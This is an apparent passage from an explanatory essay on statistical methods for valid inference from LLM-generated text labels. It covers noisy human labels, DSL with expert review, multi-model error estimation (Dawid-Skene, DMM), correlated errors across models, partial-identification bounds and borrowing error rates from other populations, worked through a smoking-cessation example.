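For subjective variables, there may be no single true value to recover. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) treats the distribution of judgements across groups of readers as the quantity of interest, and estimates it with a small amount of human annotation. Suppose a new platform rule lowers the share of posts that women find offensive by 10 points and the share that men find offensive by 2. Reporting a single effect on "offensiveness" would mean choosing, at least implicitly, how much weight to give each group's judgements.

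Dell and Rambachan still consider a random sample with expert labels the cleanest solution. Because the model does most of the labelling, a team can afford a few hundred labels from specialists who follow a written rubric and settle their disagreements. The same budget might once have bought thousands of hurried labels.

### When the human labels are noisy

If the readers make mistakes, the correction recovers the effect that their labels would give. Suppose the readers in the smoking study recognise 90% of the successes and wrongly record 5% of the failures as successes, in both groups. The corrected estimate will then approach 8.5 points instead of 10, no matter how good the model is or how many reports the readers label.

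*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) describes this problem for variables that explain an outcome, using 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. Two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. A correction based on their labels moves the estimate towards a value that is too small, the true coefficient multiplied by the ratings' reliability. Reliability is the share of the ratings' variation that reflects the advertisement and not the rater. For the features that raters disagreed about most, the uncorrected model labels sometimes gave coefficients closer to the reliability-adjusted value than the human labels did. Researchers can't easily recognise these cases from the usual validation scores.

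The proposed remedy is a second rater who works independently. For numerical ratings with random errors, the calculation is short. With r₁ and r₂ for the two ratings and Y for the outcome, the coefficient is

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,r_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)}$$

The raters' separate errors drop out of both covariances, leaving only the variation that the ratings share. The method fails if both raters misjudge the same advertisements in the same way. For yes-or-no labels the ratio is too large, because a label's errors depend on the true value.

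*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) also infers the true labels from several noisy human ones. In its simulation, two readers made random errors, and the existing corrections stayed biased even as the machine's predictions improved. The new method removed the bias, but its standard errors were larger. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy found a related problem in ratings of classroom teaching, where even experts agreed poorly. With labels that poor, standard evaluation scores can hide the quality of both the labels and the model.

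Many projects already have a partial solution, because an expert settles some of the cases that ordinary readers have labelled. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend DSL, the correction from the previous section, to this arrangement. Their corrected outcome for report i is

$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(\hat\mu_i-\hat g_i)+\frac{R_iV_i}{\pi_i\rho_i}\,(A_i-\hat\mu_i)$$

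As before, ĝ is the machine's prediction, R is 1 if people have read the report, and π is the probability that they read it. A is the expert's verdict, and μ̂ is a prediction of A that also uses the readers' labels. V is 1 if the expert has judged the report, and ρ is the probability that the expert judges a report once people have read it.

Suppose ordinary readers see 10% of the reports and the expert sees a quarter of those, so each report the readers see stands for 10 reports and each one the expert sees stands for 40. The machine gives one report a 0.1 chance of "stopped", but both readers label it "stopped", which raises the prediction to 0.9. If the expert doesn't see this report, its corrected outcome is 0.1 + 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8.1. If the expert sees it and decides "still smoking", the corrected outcome is 8.1 + 40 × (0 − 0.9) = −27.9. On average, the expert's verdicts cancel the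 readers' errors, just as the readers' labels cancel the machine's.

Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data with a true coefficient of 1. Ordinary DSL with the two readers' combined label gave estimates that were too low, as did analyses that used only one reader or only the machine. The errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.85, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Combining the readers' labels didn't help because both readers struggled with the same difficult texts. A single reader's labels still gave the overall share of positive cases to within one percentage point, so checking only that share would not have revealed the problem.

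The new method's intervals and those of a simpler method that used only the expert's verdicts both contained the true coefficient about 95% of the time. The new method's typical error was 17% smaller in the easiest setting, 10% smaller in a more realistic one, and about 1% smaller in the hardest, where the readers' labels carried little information. On some 116,000 real Wikipedia comments, the typical error fell from 0.098 to 0.083, but the true value in that test was itself an estimate from a separate panel of paid online workers.

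The expert must also judge some reports on which the readers agree, because otherwise the team never sees the mistakes the readers share. Any bias in the expert's judgments carries over into the estimate.

### Three models instead of an expert

If no label is trustworthy, a team can try to estimate the error rates from how several models agree and disagree. Suppose three models label each report "stopped" or "still smoking", and their errors are independent given the truth. Then, among people who really stopped, a model is no more or less likely to miss a report when another model has missed it, and the same holds for false positives among people who still smoke.

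Each extra model adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. The true share of successes is one more. What the team observes is how often each pattern of answers occurs. Three models can produce eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary:

| Models | Shares observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

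With three models, there are as many equations as unknowns, and the equations have one solution if every model is better than guessing. Dell and Rambachan trace this result to a 1979 article by Dawid and Skene.

The solution for the true share p has a simple form. Let C₁₂ be the covariance between models 1 and 2, which is the share of reports that both flag as "stopped" minus the product of their separate flagged shares. Let T be the average, over all reports, of the product of the three models' deviations from their own flagged shares. Then

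$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{4+\dfrac{T^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}}}$$

In the coached group, 30% really stopped. If each model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, it flags 30.5% of the reports, and any two models both flag 24.475%. Each covariance is then 0.24475 − 0.305² = 0.1517. T is 0.0516, so the fraction in the denominator is 0.762 and p(1 − p) is 0.21, which means p is either 0.3 or 0.7. Because T is positive, the team takes the smaller value, which is the true quit rate, without using any human labels.

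The result depends entirely on the independence assumption. If the three models were copies of one another, they would never disagree, so every covariance would be as large as possible and the formula would return the flagged share itself, as if the models made no errors.

### Independence among similar texts

Models can make errors on the same texts because some texts are harder than others. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) therefore requires the models' errors to be independent only among texts that share the same true value and the same observed features. These features can include the text's length, its language, the other variables in the analysis and an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's content. If all models do badly on long reports, their errors are related overall but may be unrelated among reports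 of similar length.

Their method, DMM, first estimates each model's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f for every kind of text. It then converts each label L, which is 1 or 0, into

$$M=\frac{L-f}{s-f}$$

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a "stopped" label becomes 1.118 and a "still smoking" label becomes −0.059. The converted labels average 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1 among people who really stopped and 0 among the others, so on average they equal the true values. The conversion is another bridge function, like the one for two imperfect labels of a confounder.

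With three models, the method combines the converted labels as

$$H=M_1M_2+M_1M_3+M_2M_3-2M_1M_2M_3$$

This protects the estimate from mistakes in the estimated rates. Suppose the rates for model 1 are wrong, so that M₁ averages 1.1 instead of 1 among the real successes. Then H still averages 1.1 + 1.1 + 1 − 2.2 = 1, which is correct. If two models' rates are wrong, the remaining error is the product of two small errors.

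Egami and Shin advise researchers to choose models that are likely to make different errors, not just the most accurate ones. The method needs at least three groups and requires independence only between them, so models from one company can form a single group. Human readers can form another group, even if they are less accurate than the models, as long as they don't see the models' labels. Researchers can also vary the prompts so that one misleading phrase doesn't affect every model.

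They also propose two checks. Four models give 15 observed shares and 9 unknowns, so the team can test whether the solution fits the six extra equations. It can also repeat the analysis with different sets of three models and see whether the estimates agree.

Some shared errors will pass both checks. Suppose one in five of the coached people who quit writes only about cravings and setbacks, and every model treats their reports like those of people who didn't quit. The models' answers will then be perfectly consistent with two groups of reports, recognisable successes and everything else. The method will estimate a quit rate of 24% among the coached instead of 30%, and an effect of 4 points instead of 10. Adding models won't expose the mistake if they read these reports the same way. Egami and Shin acknowledge that passing a check does not establish independence.

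A small sample of expert labels is a better test because it shows directly whether the models' errors are related. The team can also use DMM for the predictions in DSL, which gives a valid result even if the errors are related.

In the first of two tests, Egami and Shin used data on 12,973 political advertisements to compare the tone of advertising on Facebook and television. They simulated the labels so that their errors were independent. The 95% intervals from a majority vote among the three best labels contained the true coefficient only 1.8% of the time, while DMM's intervals contained it 94.8% of the time. DMM's typical error was 0.063, compared with 0.045 for an analysis that used the true values. With 15 labels, DMM's error fell to 0.047, while the majority vote's intervals still missed the true coefficient almost half of the time.

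The other test is more informative because nobody imposed independence. It used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate whether officials were less likely to report a complaint to their superiors if it accused the prefecture's government of wrongdoing. The labels came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4. Here is how the coefficients compare:

| Labels used | Estimate | Share of 95% intervals containing the benchmark |
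|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints (benchmark) | −1.04 | – |
| One model at a time, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| DSL with 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |
| DMM without expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |

DMM did far better than any single model, but its intervals missed the benchmark 14% of the time instead of 5%, which suggests that the models' errors were still related after the adjustment. Two of the three models came from the same company. With only three labels, there are no spare equations for the first check. One dataset also can't show how DMM performs when the shared errors are larger.

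### How often models err together

Different language models often make the same errors in tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

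Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even across companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

These figures don't translate directly to yes-or-no labels, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for such labels is how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared errors among nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Errors in the reference labels may account for some of the 51, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

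The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, their votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more models could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Dell and Rambachan tested whether labeling errors were independent on the congressional bills and immigration speeches described earlier, taking the original human labels as the truth. For each pair of prompts, they measured how far the joint pattern of labels departed from what independent errors would produce. They then shuffled one set of labels among texts with the same human label to find the departure that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. With two prompts for the same model, the observed departure was 3 to 6 times that threshold for the bills and 8 to 20 times for the speeches. Errors were also strongly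 correlated between different models.

These ratios measure the strength of the evidence against independence, not how strongly the errors are related, because the threshold shrinks as the number of texts grows. Mistakes in the human labels also inflate the ratios, since two models that are both right where the human label is wrong will appear to err together. Even so, departures this large make unconditional independence hard to defend. These tests didn't examine whether independence holds after adjusting for text features, as Egami and Shin assume.

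Ignoring dependence between annotators can reverse the predicted label, not just reduce precision. In an example from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), two of three annotators share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes. A formula that uses each annotator's exact error rates but assumes independence predicts the opposite label from one that accounts for the dependence.

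### Bounds that allow any dependence

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) make no assumption about how errors are related. The result is an identified set, which contains every value consistent with the data and the stated assumptions.

Without any limit on the error rates, this set includes every possible share from 0% to 100%, however many models label the texts, because their answers could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that real successes get at least as many "stopped" votes as failures doesn't help, because the two could still get equally many.

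Limits on the error rates do help. Suppose the sensitivity is at least a and one minus the false-positive rate is at least b. If the model flags a share q of the reports, the true share p must satisfy

$$\frac{q+b-1}{b}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{q}{a}$$

The upper limit assumes that every flagged report is correct and that the model missed as many successes as a allows. The lower limit assumes that it missed none and made as many false positives as b allows. (If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the limit is 0 or 1.)

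In the smoking study, the model flagged 30.5% of the coached people and 22% of the others. Suppose the team is willing to assume a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.10, so that b is 0.90:

| Group | Share flagged | Lowest true share | Highest true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached | 0.305 | 0.205/0.90 = 0.228 | 0.305/0.85 = 0.359 |
| Others | 0.220 | 0.120/0.90 = 0.133 | 0.220/0.85 = 0.259 |

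The smallest possible effect is 0.228 − 0.259 = −0.031, and the largest is 0.359 − 0.133 = 0.225. Coaching may have lowered the quit rate by as much as 3.1 points or raised it by as much as 22.5, so even the sign of the effect is undetermined. The effect is negative only if the model produces many false positives among the coached and misses many successes among the others.

If the team could assume equal error rates in both groups, the effect would be 0.085/(s − f), which is between 8.5 and 11.3 points because s − f lies between 0.75 and 1. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the possibility that the error rates differ between the groups, and a team needs a good reason to rule that out.

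Chen and colleagues applied their bounds to 1,000 texts, of which experts had judged 65% toxic:

| Model | Share labelled toxic | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Bounds on the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 15.1% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude 2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 13.7% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true share must lie within all three ranges, but here GPT-4's range lies inside the other two, so the weaker models don't narrow the range further. If the team had stored only the number of "toxic" votes for each text, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, nearly twice as wide. Researchers should therefore keep each model's answer for each text.

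Chen and colleagues took the error rates from the same 1,000 texts, and the range widened to 46.8%–74.4% when they allowed for the uncertainty in those rates. A team with such a sample doesn't need bounds, because it can calculate the share directly. If GPT-4's error rates are exactly those in the table, the true share is (0.562 − 0.129)/(0.795 − 0.129) = 65%, the same as the experts' figure. The bounds are useful when the team has only rough limits on the error rates, taken from other tasks or published tests.

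The data can also contradict the limits. Suppose a second model flags 45% of the coached people's reports, and the team assumes the same limits for it. The true share would then be at least 0.35/0.90 = 38.9%, but the first model's results imply at most 35.9%. At least one model must be worse than the team assumed.

Chen and colleagues extend the bounds to regressions in which the hidden variable explains an outcome, as a treatment does. A computer program searches over all assignments of true values that fit the data and the limits. The search must also account for the outcomes, because units that the models mislabel may have unusual outcomes.

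### The error level at which a conclusion breaks

A team may find it hard to defend one particular limit. It can instead report how large the errors would have to be before the conclusion changes. Let e be the highest rate allowed for both kinds of error, and let D be the difference between the two flagged shares. The effect then lies between

$$\frac{D-e}{1-e}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{D+e}{1-e}$$

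In the smoking study, D is 8.5 points:

| Highest error rate allowed | Possible effect, in points |
|---|---|
| 2% | +6.6 to +10.7 |
| 5% | +3.7 to +14.2 |
| 8.5% | 0 to +18.6 |
| 10% | −1.7 to +20.6 |
| 15% | −7.6 to +27.6 |

The sign of an estimated effect is safe as long as neither error rate exceeds the observed difference between the groups. For coaching that difference is 8.5 points, so the conclusion that it helps breaks down at an error rate of 8.5%. With 10,000 people in each group, chance could account for about 1.2 points of the difference, so a cautious team would put the breakdown level at about 7.3%.

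This standard is hard to meet. In Kotte's test of small models on hate speech, false-positive rates ranged from 24% to 60%. Newer models do better, but a study with an observed difference of 2 points would need error rates below 2%. A separate limit for each kind of error may be easier to defend. With a sensitivity of at least 0.85, the smoking result holds only if the false-positive rate is below 6.2%.

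Dell and Rambachan suggest comparing such levels with benchmark results to show how much worse the model would have to perform than it did on the benchmark before the conclusion changes. Researchers can make a similar comparison for how strongly two models' errors are related. But most benchmarks consist of exam questions and programming tasks and report only accuracy, so they are a poor guide to a model's error rates on reports about smoking.

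### Borrowing labels from another population

Sometimes trustworthy labels exist only for people outside the study. Suppose an earlier study in another town used the same model and also gave everyone a breath test. Half of its participants had stopped smoking, and the model had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The new study has only the model's labels, so to use the earlier results, the team needs to assume that some measure of the model's accuracy is the same in both towns.

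Outcome stability means that people with the same label are as likely to have stopped in one place as in the other. In the earlier study, 94.7% of flagged people and 9.5% of unflagged people had stopped. The team applies these percentages to the new flagged and unflagged groups.

Measurement stability means that people with the same true status are equally likely to get a "stopped" label in both places. Sensitivity and false-positive rate then carry over, and the team calculates the true share as (q − f)/(s − f). The two assumptions give different answers:

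| What carries over | Coached | Others | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having stopped, given the label | 35.5% | 28.3% | +7.2 points |
| Chance of each label, given the truth | 30.0% | 20.0% | +10.0 points |

The two assumptions can't both hold here, because precision falls as the outcome gets rarer. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, 95% of the flagged people have really quit if the overall quit rate is 50%, but only 82% have if it is 20%. Dell and Rambachan show that the assumptions are compatible only if the overall rate is the same in both populations or the true outcome can be determined exactly from the labels.

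They also calculate the error that results from assuming the wrong kind of stability. In their example, κ, the squared correlation between the labels and the true values in the earlier study, is 0.72. If measurement stability holds but the team assumes outcome stability, its estimate is the true effect multiplied by κ, or 7.2 points instead of 10. If outcome stability holds but the team assumes measurement stability, its estimate is the true effect divided by κ, or 13.8 points.

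To choose between measurement stability and outcome stability, the team should ask whether the outcome produces the text or the text only predicts the outcome. A person who has stopped smoking writes about having stopped, so the outcome produces the text and measurement stability is the natural starting point. If a model reads application letters to predict who will later drop out of university, the letters come before the outcome, so the team should start from outcome stability, although the link between letters and dropping out may differ between universities.

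*Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) uses measurement stability to estimate treatment effects from satellite images when the experiment recorded no outcomes. It assumes that, among people or places with the same outcome and the same treatment, the measurements are distributed the same way across studies. If nobody in the earlier study had coaching, its error rates may not apply to the coached group, because coaching can change how people write.

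The team can partly check measurement stability. If sensitivity is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, the model must flag between 5% and 90% of any group, so a flagged share of 3% would disprove the assumption. Different measurements, such as labels from two models, should also give the same effect if the assumption holds. The team can't check outcome stability this way, because nobody observes the true values in the new study.

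Evidence on how well measurements transfer to new places comes mostly from satellite data. Dell and Rambachan cite a study of 115 social and environmental variables in which the share of variation that predictions explained fell from 0.44 to 0.22 when the test areas were far from the training areas. In their own exercise, a model of living standards trained in Kenya lost about 80% of its predictive advantage in Ethiopia. But a loss of accuracy doesn't show which assumption fails, and a less accurate measurement can still give an unbiased effect estimate if its error rates are known.

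A team can also report how far the model's error rates could drift before its conclusion changed. Suppose that in each group of the smoking study, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate may differ from those in the earlier town by up to δ. The smallest possible effect is then (0.085 − 2δ)/0.85, which reaches zero when δ is about 0.042. The finding that coaching helps holds if every rate stays within 4 percentage points of its earlier value, but larger drifts in opposite directions for the two groups could reverse it.
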